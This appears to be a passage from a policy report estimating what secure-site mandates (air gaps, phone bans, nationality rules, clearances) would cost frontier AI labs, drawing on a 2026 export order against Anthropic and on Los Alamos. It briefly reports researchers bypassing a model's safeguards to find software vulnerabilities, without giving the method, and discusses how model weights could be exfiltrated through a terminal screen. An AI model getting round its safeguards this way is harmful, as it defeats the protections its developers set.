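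A 27-hour horizon refers to the time a skilled person would need for a task, not how long an agent can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains this distinction, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At four times human speed, a 27-hour task would take an agent just under seven hours. A researcher could assign more than three days' work before leaving the office and have an even chance of finding it done in the morning. Otherwise, the researcher would find a failure that checking at eleven that night might have caught.

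Agents probably do worse than this on real research, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's internal data with estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times the length in the internal data. If Naam is right, agents still need frequent supervision on the work that labs give them.

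Better models may need human intervention less often, which would make remote checks less valuable. But they also take on longer tasks, so each failure wastes more time. It is hard to say which effect will be larger.

A rough, provisional estimate assumes that each researcher leaves one important task running on each of 230 working nights and that half of these tasks get stuck. It also assumes that checking from home now rescues half of the stuck tasks, and that the researcher loses a quarter of the next day for each one not rescued. Without the checks, each researcher would lose about 14 more days a year. Only the share of tasks that get stuck is based on data, and only loosely.

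Losing after-hours access would affect some researchers much more than others. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the median OpenAI researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for agents, while those at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000. The heaviest users would have the most agents idle overnight.

### A training run fails at 2 a.m.

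A lab's largest training runs are different because the lab can afford to pay people to watch them. If a machine failure stops such a run at two in the morning and the automatic restart does not work, the whole cluster stands idle until someone fixes the problem.

The engineer on call needs 15 minutes to wake up and get to a keyboard or a car, then 30 minutes to find the fault and restart the run. The drive to a site in San Francisco takes half an hour, and the drive to Livermore takes an hour with no traffic. The two-person rule requires two people to make the trip. A night shift would notice the failure within five minutes.

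How often hardware fails after hours depends on the cluster. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), on a family of Chinese language models, reports an average of four days between core hardware failures. That would mean about 59 failures a year outside 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. on weekdays.

| Response | Cluster-hours lost at 2 a.m. | Cluster-hours lost a year | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
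| Fix from home | 0.75 | 44 | One person on call |
| Drive to a San Francisco site | 1.25 | 74 | Two people on call |
| Drive to Livermore | 1.75 | 103 | Two people on call |
| Two people on site every night and weekend | 0.6 | 34 | About six full-time jobs |
| Nobody until the next working morning | 6.5 | 1,170 | None |

The last row is so bad because a run that fails on Friday evening isn't restarted until Monday. No lab would accept that for its main run, so it would either have staff drive in when a run fails or keep a permanent shift on site. Even the drive to Livermore adds only 59 cluster-hours a year to what the lab loses now, or 0.7% of the cluster's time.

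Frontier clusters are probably much larger than the one behind these figures, so they would fail more often. A cluster with ten times as many machines would fail about every ten hours, and the drive to Livermore would add almost 7% to the length of the run. The engineers on call would also get very little sleep. An on-site shift would then be the only sensible choice, and it would restart the run slightly faster than someone at home. The air gap would cost the lab about six salaries for its main run, but it wouldn't delay research.

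An air-gapped network cannot send the alarm that wakes the engineers, but this is easy to solve by having a guard phone them when a warning light comes on.

The night shift would help much less with everything else on the network. A lab with 1,000 researchers might have several thousand small experiments and agent tasks running on any night, and two technicians would not know what each was for. They could restart one that had crashed, but they could not judge whether an agent had misunderstood its instructions.

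AI models inside the network could take over some of this. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs. An agent on the protected network needs no outside connection to watch a run, so it could work behind the air gap. It would still miss about one problem in five if that rate held at night. After the events of July, a lab might also hesitate to leave agents in charge of a network that holds its model weights while almost everyone is asleep.

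### Can an internal model replace the internet?

Defenders of a mandate could similarly argue that researchers need the open internet less than they used to, because they can now ask an AI model about an error message or a software library instead of searching the web. A lab can run its best models, including unreleased ones, inside the secure network, so its staff might hardly notice losing the web.

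This is largely right for questions about established knowledge, if the model inside the secure network is good. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants spent eight hours making a training script run faster, with random assignment to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot was small and tested only one task, but a model one generation behind could evidently slow researchers far more than the lack of web pages would.

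An approval process that delays new models would therefore be a serious drawback. But covered staff who get an unreleased model months before anyone outside may gain more from it than they lose by giving up the web.

The argument is weaker for anything recent. A model's training data doesn't include papers published after it was trained, and the model can describe a new software package but can't supply it. The lab could bring in copies of new papers and popular software every day through its screening area, with a delay of perhaps a day for most items and longer for unusual ones. Researchers would also lose access to other companies' models, which some prefer for particular jobs.

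Researchers without access to sources also can't yet trust internal models to do the work for them. Epoch AI gave six models, including two of the strongest available, real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. People still have to check a model's output, and they often use the web to do it.

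If a researcher lost 15 minutes a day by working without internet access, that would add up to about seven working days a year. An internal model and daily imports might save half of that time.

| Loss | Cause | Assumption | Days a year per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone during the day | Device ban | Two five-minute trips to a locker each day | 5 |
| Laptop at home | Device ban or air gap | Two hours a week not made up on site | 11.5 |
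| Remote checks on jobs | Air gap | One stuck task in two now rescued from home | 14 |
| Open internet | Air gap | 15 minutes a day, half of it saved by internal models | 4 |

The total loss is about 35 days, or 15% of a working year. A researcher who never works or checks on anything after leaving the office would lose only nine days. These estimates are uncertain, and the true total could easily be half or double. But under any plausible assumptions, most of the loss comes from the air gap, so arguments about phones get more attention than they deserve.

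### Locked-down terminals

A lab might recover some of this time by giving staff a laptop for use at home. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, who proposed using SCIFs for outside audits, also describe a laptop that serves only as a screen and keyboard. Its operating system only checks the user's identity and opens an encrypted link to the company's research system. All files and programs stay on the company's machines, and the user sees only an image of them. The company could watch for unusual activity and lock the laptop remotely.

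Such a terminal would restore almost all evening work and remote checks. It would also break the air gap that the SL5 draft requires, so a lab could use one only under a weaker standard.

How much security the lab would give up depends on what it is protecting. A thief who filmed the screen while it displayed a two-terabyte model as ordinary text, at 2,500 bytes a page and one page a second, would need about 25 years to copy the whole model. A program that drew the data as dense patterns of dots would be far quicker, so the lab would have to detect such programs, but a terminal still makes stealing weights slow and conspicuous.

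The terminals do very little to protect research techniques. It takes one second to photograph a page that explains a training method, and a partner or flatmate can read it over the user's shoulder. The terminals therefore suit a mandate that protects only weights, which would cover few people anyway, but are of little use for the larger group who know the secrets.

A more limited terminal might suit both groups. It could show only job numbers, each marked "running" or "stopped", with a button to restart each job. A thief would learn almost nothing from it, though someone who broke into the link could interrupt the lab's work. A researcher could restart a crashed experiment late at night, but could not help an agent that had misunderstood its task, because that requires reading what the agent has written.

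## Clearance-style rules: the June 2026 order on foreign nationals at Anthropic

A clearance-style rule admits people to protected work only after vetting or excludes them by nationality. It can stop a researcher's work altogether, whereas someone without a phone or an evening login can still do a full day's work on site. The US government imposed such a rule on Anthropic in June 2026. For two weeks, it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's newest models, regardless of how often they came to the office.

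### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. ET on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He demanded an "individually-validated license" before any export of either model, and he counted access by a foreign national inside the United States as an export, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order covered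 its own foreign employees.

Officials said they were concerned about misuse of the models and did not cite theft by staff. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models, according to the Reuters story *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026). *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

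Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all users and left its other models running. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) notes that Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too. Anthropic announced the suspension for "all users" without mentioning staff, so it is less clear whether American employees kept access.

The bar on foreign staff ended in two stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, dated 26 June, in which Lutnick dropped the license requirement on Mythos 5 for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June. The bar lasted 14 days for Mythos 5 and 18 days for Fable 5. Because the two are the same underlying model, 14 days is probably the better measure of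 how long the order kept foreign researchers from the technology.

### The effect on research

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much research Anthropic lost. The company's account of the episode covers safeguards, customers and negotiations, but not its researchers' work.

The 14 days included ten weekdays, so every 100 foreign researchers would have lost at most 1,000 researcher-days, and only if they had done no work at all. They surely did some, since Anthropic's other models still worked. In METR's small pilot, people using Fable 5 needed 4.4 hours to match eight hours of work with the older Opus 4.6. If losing Fable 5 slowed all research that much, each person would have lost about four and a half of the ten days. The real figure was probably lower, because Anthropic's staff could still use Opus 4.8, which is newer than Opus 4.6.

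That calculation only covers people who used the model as a tool. People who were studying or improving Fable 5 itself couldn't substitute an older model. Anthropic spent those weeks training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the bypass that Amazon had found. Until 26 June, any foreign nationals on that team presumably couldn't test the classifier on the model it was meant to protect. Anthropic still had a version that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases by the end of the month, so the most urgent work went ahead, though less urgent work may have stopped completely.

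Two weeks is also too short to observe the larger effects of a nationality rule, because hardly anyone resigns, sells a house or hires a replacement that quickly. The order cut off customers as well as staff, which created strong pressure to end it quickly. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. A rule that barred only foreign researchers would inconvenience far fewer outsiders, so it might last much longer.

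The order is much better evidence of how quickly such a rule can take effect. Relocation gives staff a few months to decide, and even a phone ban has to wait for lockers. This order took effect on a Friday afternoon, and good office attendance did not lessen its impact.

### Why it could happen overnight

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for something that may not have required one before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never on this scale. Earlier letters named particular buyers, while this one covered every foreign national in the world.

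Lutnick may not have had the power to issue this order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had also said that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests it lacked that authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued by the end of June.

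These doubts would matter less for a secure-site mandate, because letting a researcher handle weights, source code or a secret training technique is much closer to what export law ordinarily covers than letting a customer type questions into a website. Even if a court eventually struck down an order, the lab would have to obey it in the meantime or risk penalties.

### Deemed exports and technology control plans

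US law restricted foreign employees' access to technology long before frontier labs existed. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's country of nationality. Green card holders do not count as foreign persons under these rules, so the June order may not have covered them, though Anthropic described it as covering "any foreign national".

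When a deemed export needs a license, the employer applies for one person at a time and sends a résumé, which officials check for signs that the technology might end up elsewhere. The employee must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. Nationals of partner countries often don't need a license for some technologies, but Just Security notes that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. The separate rules for arms exports are stricter, with a policy of refusing licenses for Chinese nationals.

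These rules could affect AI labs without any new order. A researcher who tests whether an unreleased model can help someone make a chemical weapon may see controlled information in the model's output. If that researcher is a foreign national, the test might count as an export.

Chipmakers, aerospace firms and universities manage the problem with technology control plans, written procedures for who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A lab with a secure site would already have the walls and the isolated network, so screening people would probably be the hardest part left. An AI lab would also need to log employees' prompts and its models' responses, because a model can produce controlled information that isn't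 in any file, and ordinary logs of who opened a file would miss it.

### Three kinds of rule

Proposals for vetting AI researchers often run together rules that would affect very different people.

| Rule | Who waits | Who is excluded | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar by nationality | Foreign staff who apply for a license | Every foreign national without a license | Until the government lifts the bar or grants a license, or the person gets a green card |
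| Graduated company vetting | Staff in sensitive jobs | People who fail the checks or refuse them | Probably weeks for the checks; exclusion could be permanent |
| Government clearance | All covered staff, including citizens | Nearly all non-citizens, and citizens who fail | Months for the checks; non-citizens need citizenship first |

The June order barred people by nationality. It was fast because it required no investigations, but it treated a Canadian who had worked at Anthropic for years the same as a new hire from Russia.

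Graduated vetting matches the checks to the job, as the SL5 draft's five tiers do. In Just Security's version, most staff need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. People who use unreleased models or test them for weapons knowledge also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could copy raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards face something close to a clearance investigation, with a long questionnaire and continuous monitoring. Most of a research department could pass the first stage in days.

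A government clearance is slower and in practice includes a nationality rule, because the United States normally clears only its own citizens. A green card holder usually has to wait five years before applying for citizenship. Citizens have to wait too, since Top Secret clearances for contractors' staff were taking roughly eight months in late 2024. The queue may be shorter or longer now, so this two-year-old figure is best treated as an assumption.

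### California's law on background reports

A lab that vets its own staff faces a legal problem that the government mostly avoids. Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer gets a background report from an outside firm. The employer must tell the person in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and let the person ask for a copy of the report.

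The paperwork takes little time. The main difficulty is the copy, which could show a foreign agent who applied for a job which contacts had raised suspicion. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all. A lab that can't investigate discreetly may do a weaker check or quietly stop hiring people from certain countries. If it stopped hiring them, it would lose researchers and still not catch any agents it already employs.

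Just Security offers two remedies. The government could investigate, keep the sensitive findings to itself and send the lab only a recommendation on access. Or Congress could override the procedural parts of the state laws for a small set of sensitive AI jobs. The first may already be possible. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued a week before the letter to Anthropic, directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which may include help with vetting. If the government's investigators have a long backlog, however, the lab's researchers would have to wait too.

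### How many researchers are foreign

The cost of a nationality rule depends mostly on the share of covered staff who are foreign nationals, and no frontier lab seems to have published that figure. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, reports that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals. Anthropic warned investors about visa measures against its personnel in its October filing for a stock market listing, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026), the company did not say how many people these measures might affect.

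The broadest estimate comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It found that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure includes immigrants who have become citizens or permanent residents, and Americans who studied abroad, so the share of foreign nationals whom a nationality rule would exclude must be lower, perhaps much lower.

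MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker classifies researchers by where they took their first degree. A Just Security article cites it as showing that 38% of those who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had studied in China, up from 29% five years earlier. People with degrees from Chinese universities were usually born in China, but many of these researchers will have changed nationality since, and conference authors differ from lab staff. The same article reports that 72% of China-educated AI researchers work at American institutions. That can hardly be true of all of them, because Chinese companies and universities employ so many, and it may refer only to an elite group.

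Two company figures are more specific but cover few people. When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's superintelligence lab in June 2025, he named 11 researchers joining it. All 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times story. These were star hires, and their birthplaces don't show who had become a citizen.

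*Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that 219 people at Anthropic had approved H-1B visas, the main US visa for skilled workers, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. Some of them may have left or received green cards. The count excludes people on other visas and doesn't show how many of the 219 do research.

On this evidence, foreign nationals are very likely a substantial minority of frontier researchers, and possibly a majority on some teams. For a whole research department, 30% to 40% non-citizens seems a reasonable guess, but it could easily be wrong by ten points in either direction.

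### An example with 1,000 covered staff

Suppose a lab has 1,000 covered staff, of whom 600 are US citizens, 100 are permanent residents and 300 are other foreign nationals. All of them already work in the office five days a week.

The example uses the estimates for a distant site, in which the lab loses 230 researcher-days replacing each person who leaves when hundreds leave at once, and 115 when only a few do. Company vetting takes six weeks and government clearance takes eight months, and 3% of people fail each one. People waiting for either can do unprotected work worth half as much to the lab as their usual work.

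Interim access, meaning permission to carry on with protected work during the checks, removes the waiting loss entirely.

| Rule | People excluded | Researcher-days lost to exclusion | Researcher-days lost to waiting | Total with interim access | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar by nationality | 300 | 69,000 | 0 | 69,000 | 69,000 |
| Company vetting | 30 | 3,450 | 15,000 | 3,450 | 18,450 |
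| Government clearance | 418 | 96,140 | 46,000 | 96,140 | 142,140 |

The clearance rule excludes all 400 non-citizens and the 18 citizens who fail to get clearance. The 600 citizens each work at half value for 153 working days while they wait, which accounts for the 46,000 days lost to waiting.

The department therefore loses 1.5% of one year's work under company vetting with interim access, and 62% under a government clearance without interim access. These losses are mostly one-off, and the lab would recover part of them if the excluded people stayed on unprotected projects. Every row of the table would be the same if everyone now worked from home two days a week, so this is the part of a secure-site mandate where already working in person does not reduce a lab's losses.

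The results are most sensitive to the number of non-citizens. With another 100 foreign nationals, the lab would lose 23,000 more researcher-days under a nationality bar. Each extra month in the clearance queue would add 5,750 lost researcher-days if the lab had no interim access.

Replacing the excluded staff could also take longer than the example assumes. Under a clearance rule the replacements must be citizens, and every other lab subject to the rule would be trying to hire them too. Anthropic complained to the government in 2023 of a "domestic shortage" of qualified workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). The replacements would then have to wait for their own clearances, which would add about 32,000 researcher-days if none of them had interim access.

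Immigration rules could make exclusion harder to reverse. If a lab dismisses an excluded employee on an H-1B visa, that person can stay in the country for 60 days, and Rahman reports that the administration has proposed ending this grace period. Under a nationality bar based on export law, a green card would end the exclusion, but the government has suspended Microsoft, among others, from a programme that many foreign workers need to get one. Someone at Microsoft AI might therefore stay excluded for years longer than an employee with the same record at another lab.

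Interim access would save researchers' time, but it would also give a foreign agent several more months among the lab's secrets. That risk is easier to accept for existing staff than for new hires, because existing staff already know the current techniques and keeping them out for eight months would only stop them from learning new ones. A lab could reasonably let them keep working while new hires wait. If it hired 200 covered staff a year, and each worked at half their usual value during an eight-month wait, it would lose around 15,000 researcher-days every year. It could reduce this loss by starting the checks as soon as a candidate accepted the job.

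### Exclude by nationality or vet by conduct

Even before the Anthropic letter, some members of the administration had suggested keeping foreign employees at American labs away from frontier models, according to The Information, which reported that industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June. The offer of help with vetting became public the same month, so the government was considering two different answers to the same problem.

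The best reason for excluding foreign nationals is that a state can put pressure on people who have done nothing wrong. It can threaten an employee's parents, for example, and a background check can't reveal a threat that nobody has made yet. Companies are also poor investigators, as Thiergart and colleagues concede, but they can check a passport in a minute.

But citizenship is a crude guide to who is vulnerable. A naturalised American with parents in Shanghai faces the same threat as a Chinese citizen with parents there, yet the nationality rule would admit the American and exclude the Chinese citizen. It would also admit an American-born engineer who is vulnerable because they need money.

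Just Security argues for judging people by their contacts and conduct, and points to a provision in the arms-export rules that already does so in some cases. Under that provision, the employer looks for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, business ties, or continuing contact with their agents or citizens. Nationality alone is not a reason to refuse access.

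Almost every Chinese researcher has continuing contact with Chinese citizens, starting with family. If a lab read the test strictly, it would exclude nearly as many people as a nationality bar would, after a long investigation of each. If it ignored family altogether, it would miss the kind of pressure that most worries supporters of exclusion. Vetting by conduct lets a lab keep many researchers it would lose under a nationality bar only if the vetters can tell ordinary family life from a real hold over someone. The two sides mainly disagree about whether vetters can do this, and there seems to be no public evidence on how often they judge correctly.

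Excluded people might also join a competitor. Just Security warns that shutting foreigners out of American AI would push the field's best researchers abroad, and notes that Beijing actively recruits leading researchers, even those with no ties to China. If many of the people an American lab excluded joined a Chinese one, they would take what they remembered of the American lab's techniques with them. A sudden bar on existing staff could then cause some of the leaks it was meant to prevent. This objection is much weaker for new hires, who don't know the techniques yet.

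The case for excluding foreign nationals is strongest for the people who look after model weights. A lab that needs 50 of them could choose from its 600 citizens and lose very little research, even if it also made them wait for a government clearance. But hundreds of people need to know the lab's techniques, and excluding foreigners from that work would remove a large part of the team that invents them. For techniques, graduated vetting with interim access for existing staff seems clearly better, unless it misses foreign agents much more often than a nationality rule would.

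## All the rules together: Los Alamos National Laboratory

A strict mandate would impose several of these burdens on the same people. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons in New Mexico about 45 minutes' drive from Santa Fe, has worked this way for decades. Its weapons staff live far from any big city, need a high-level clearance and can use classified networks only in secure rooms.

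The Manhattan Project chose the mesa during the Second World War partly because it was remote and easy to defend, and its scientists built a working bomb in about three years. The project is the best-known case of leading researchers moving to the desert for secret work, but they went because of a war and could expect to leave when it ended. The wartime laboratory also took advice from foreigners such as the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. Weapons work there now requires a Q clearance, which is similar to Top Secret and open only to US citizens.

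### Plenty of recruits, too few houses

The laboratory employed 16,487 people in the year to September 2025 and paid them $2.04 billion, or about $124,000 each, according to its *Laboratory economic impact FY 2025* (2026). Like researchers at the frontier labs, its staff were already used to working in person. When President Trump ordered federal workers back to the office in January 2025, the laboratory's director, Thom Mason, said in ExchangeMonitor's *LANL director says Trump return to office order doesn't affect the lab* (2025) that the order did not affect his staff, who work mainly on site.

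Despite all the rules, the laboratory can recruit in large numbers and keep most of the people it hires. According to AIP, Mason said the laboratory hired 2,500 people in 2023, its peak year, and that normal turnover is probably about 800 a year. That turnover is roughly 5% of the workforce. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024) examined seven American nuclear weapons sites, including Los Alamos. Their attrition was comparable to the government's and well below private industry's, though it jumped in 2021 and 2022, when record numbers of Americans were leaving their jobs. The sites also generally met their staffing plans.

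Housing has been a bigger problem. The laboratory grew by about half in five years while the county gained only 400 residents, according to Western Spaces' *Los Alamos Market Demand Study* (2025), a summary by a consultancy that worked for the county. The study put the rental vacancy rate at 0.8%. Its figure of 18,500 employees is higher than the laboratory's own count, so the growth may be somewhat overstated. But other accounts also describe a housing shortage. In Los Alamos Daily Post's *LANL Shares Two Major Needs With County Council*, a laboratory official says only 44 houses were on the market one June.

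More than 65% of employees therefore live outside Los Alamos County. *'People live here'* (Mencinger, 2025) reports that over 4,100 of them lived in Santa Fe County in 2024. A person who drives 45 minutes each way on 230 days a year spends 345 hours on the road. Some travel much farther. Albuquerque is more than 90 miles away, and residents of its county earned $133 million from the laboratory, enough to pay over a thousand people at the laboratory's average salary.

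The best-paid staff seem to avoid the drive by living in Los Alamos County. At most 35% of employees live there, and they earn $819 million in total, an average of at least $142,000. Employees who live elsewhere average at most $114,000. AI researchers could outbid most people for a house near a remote site, but if a thousand of them arrived together, they would mostly be bidding against one another. *The LANL effect* (Easterling, 2025) reports that growth at the laboratory has already strained the housing market in Santa Fe.

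### Buses, relocation money and slow approval of pay

Los Alamos National Laboratory tries to make up for its location with money and transport. Its job advertisement *Chief Human Resources Officer* offers flexible schedules, retirement contributions of up to 9.5% of pay, and extensive relocation packages for people from more than 50 miles away. Commuters can use express buses, a train to Santa Fe with connecting buses, and carpools, according to the laboratory's *Transportation for Lab Employees*. The laboratory also has an internal taxi service, because walking to a meeting across the site can take 45 minutes.

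Los Alamos may get more commuter transport. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025) describes a new power to reimburse the companies that run the weapons sites for their employees' commuting services. The Los Alamos contractor had proposed such services, while the contractors at the other seven sites had no plans to. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that oversees these sites, expects some of the benefits to be hard to measure.

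An AI company could respond faster and spend more. NNSA has to review any change in pay or benefits that raises a contract's cost, and some contractors complain that this is slow. A remote location may do more harm to employers with even less freedom over pay. The Energy Department's nuclear cleanup office, which employs federal staff, had 33% of its Los Alamos posts vacant in September 2023, against 17% office-wide, according to E&E News' *Workforce shortage plagues DOE’s nuclear cleanup office*. But field offices can be small, so a few empty posts could explain much of the difference.

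### OpenAI's models on Venado

Los Alamos also has some experience putting a frontier model behind an air gap. In January 2025 it announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, its newest supercomputer, and move the machine to a classified network.

In May an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then the company's latest reasoning model, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. At first, scientists used the system for many kinds of research. By late August it was running on the classified network for weapons work and other national security research, and Los Alamos shared it with the two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore.

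Users type questions at their desktop computers, as they would with any chatbot. Those desktops are presumably in secure rooms, since NPR (2025) reports that staff can reach the classified weapons networks only from specific terminals in such rooms. Demand was overwhelming from the start, and Gary Grider, who runs the laboratory's high-performance computing, told Vox he was surprised how quickly people came to depend on the model. Los Alamos has since reported that use increased over the partnership's first year. This supports the argument that a good internal model can replace part of what researchers lose when they can't use the open internet.

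OpenAI's staff seem to have a small role. When it announced the partnership, OpenAI promised that its researchers with security clearances would consult on AI safety. The number of these researchers and how often they visit do not seem to be public, and nothing suggests that they moved to New Mexico. OpenAI developed the model under its usual working conditions and delivered a finished copy. Venado is therefore closer to a mandate that protects only weights, and it does not test frontier research inside a secure site.

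Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, within driving distance of San Francisco, can use Venado, a classified machine nearly 900 miles away at Los Alamos. The government evidently trusts its encrypted links enough to connect weapons researchers to distant computers. This is a reason to give AI labs the same encryption equipment instead of moving their researchers, though the laboratories' links may be too slow for some of an AI lab's work.

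Moving Venado to the classified network cut off a number of unclassified projects that had been using the machine, although the laboratory had always planned the move. Partly for this reason, Los Alamos is getting two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, one for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science. NNSA (2026) says Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build them. An AI lab would likewise have to divide its chips between the two sides of an air gap. Idle chips on one side could not help with a backlog on the other. Because the field is short of computing power, this might delay research more than the phone ban would.

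Later agreements have also mostly brought models, rather than AI company staff, to the national laboratories. Many belong to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up science with AI. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of its projects, according to Horwath's *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (2026). In July 2026 OpenAI promised about 2,000 of the programme's researchers access to Codex, its coding agent, and gave some laboratory leaders early access to new models (OpenAI, *Advancing the next era of national science*, 2026). Meta has described the use of its models at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, across the bay from San Francisco.

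Keeping some work unclassified lets a laboratory use people without clearances and collaborate with outsiders, but gives spies an easier target. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that data staging areas, training systems and cloud tools often sit outside the air-gapped networks, where an intruder could steal AI secrets without entering a classified system. A lab protecting its techniques could therefore leave less of its work outside those networks than Los Alamos does.

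### How the burdens interact

Some of the burdens overlap, so adding the losses from each would overstate the total. In the earlier examples, a lab with 1,000 covered staff lost 418 to a government clearance rule and 750 to a distant site. Those losses add up to 1,168, which is more than the number of covered staff.

The same two rules make each other worse for recruitment. The table assumes that candidates resemble the existing staff and that their willingness to move is unrelated to their citizenship.

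| Rule | People left out of 1,000 | Candidates needed for each hire |
|---|---|---|
| Government clearance | 582 | 1.7 |
| Distant site | 250 | 4 |
| Both | About 145 | About 7 |

The true result could be worse. Foreign researchers have already moved to another country for their careers, so they may be more willing than most to move again, but the clearance rule would exclude them. NNSA's experience also suggests that a small pool of workers can run out. In 2022 it said the company running Los Alamos had "already depleted the local talent pool in northern New Mexico", according to *GAO* (2022), a release from the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against the laboratory's expansion.

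A device ban also shrinks the pool of candidates a little. ClearanceJobs (2012) describes an earlier GAO finding that the ban on personal phones, email and social media in NNSA's secure areas put off younger candidates. The finding is old, and people depend on their phones more now. But the official who described the housing shortage also said the vast majority of newcomers to Los Alamos were 35 or younger, so the ban evidently doesn't keep young people away altogether.

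The ban probably matters more when people live far from work. A parent who works ten minutes from the school and misses a message until lunch can still collect a sick child fairly soon. For a parent who lives in Santa Fe, an hour's delay while the phone is in a locker adds to a 45-minute drive. Each evening check on an experiment would also take someone in Santa Fe an hour and a half of driving.

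However, an isolated site with enough housing could make after-hours work easier than in San Francisco. A researcher who lived a few minutes' walk from the secure building could go in at eleven at night, look at the results and be home by half past. The site's isolation would therefore partly make up for the loss of remote access if there were enough housing nearby, and make the loss worse if there were not. Los Alamos has too few houses to get much of this benefit, and an AI lab would have to build housing before its staff arrived.

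Turnover also increases the time lost to vetting. Suppose a lab has 1,000 cleared researchers, 5% leave each year, as at Los Alamos, and each replacement's work is worth half as much during the eight months they wait for clearance. The lab loses about 3,800 researcher-days a year. If distance and device rules doubled the turnover, it would lose about 7,700, even with no change to the vetting.

The strength of these interactions at Los Alamos is unknown. GAO found that NNSA does not collect exit survey results or data on how long its contractors take to fill certain posts. The contractors may have better records, but NNSA, which funds the laboratory, can't say how many people leave because of the commute, the clearance or the pay.

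### People who chose Los Alamos

Turnover at Los Alamos is 5%, whereas about three-quarters of the staff whose jobs moved from Washington to Kansas City refused to go. The difference is probably due mainly to selection. The Washington employees learned of the move after they had taken their jobs. People who join Los Alamos know about the location and the clearance when they apply, and most people who dislike those terms never join. If only one candidate in seven were able and willing to take a job, the turnover rate would not include the other six.

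Many Los Alamos employees did not have to give up much to live there. Just over 40% of the laboratory's regular employees are native New Mexicans, and 29% have a degree from a college or university in the state. A physicist who grew up in Española can stay near family by working at the laboratory. A researcher with a flat in San Francisco and a partner who works there would have to leave home to take a job like that.

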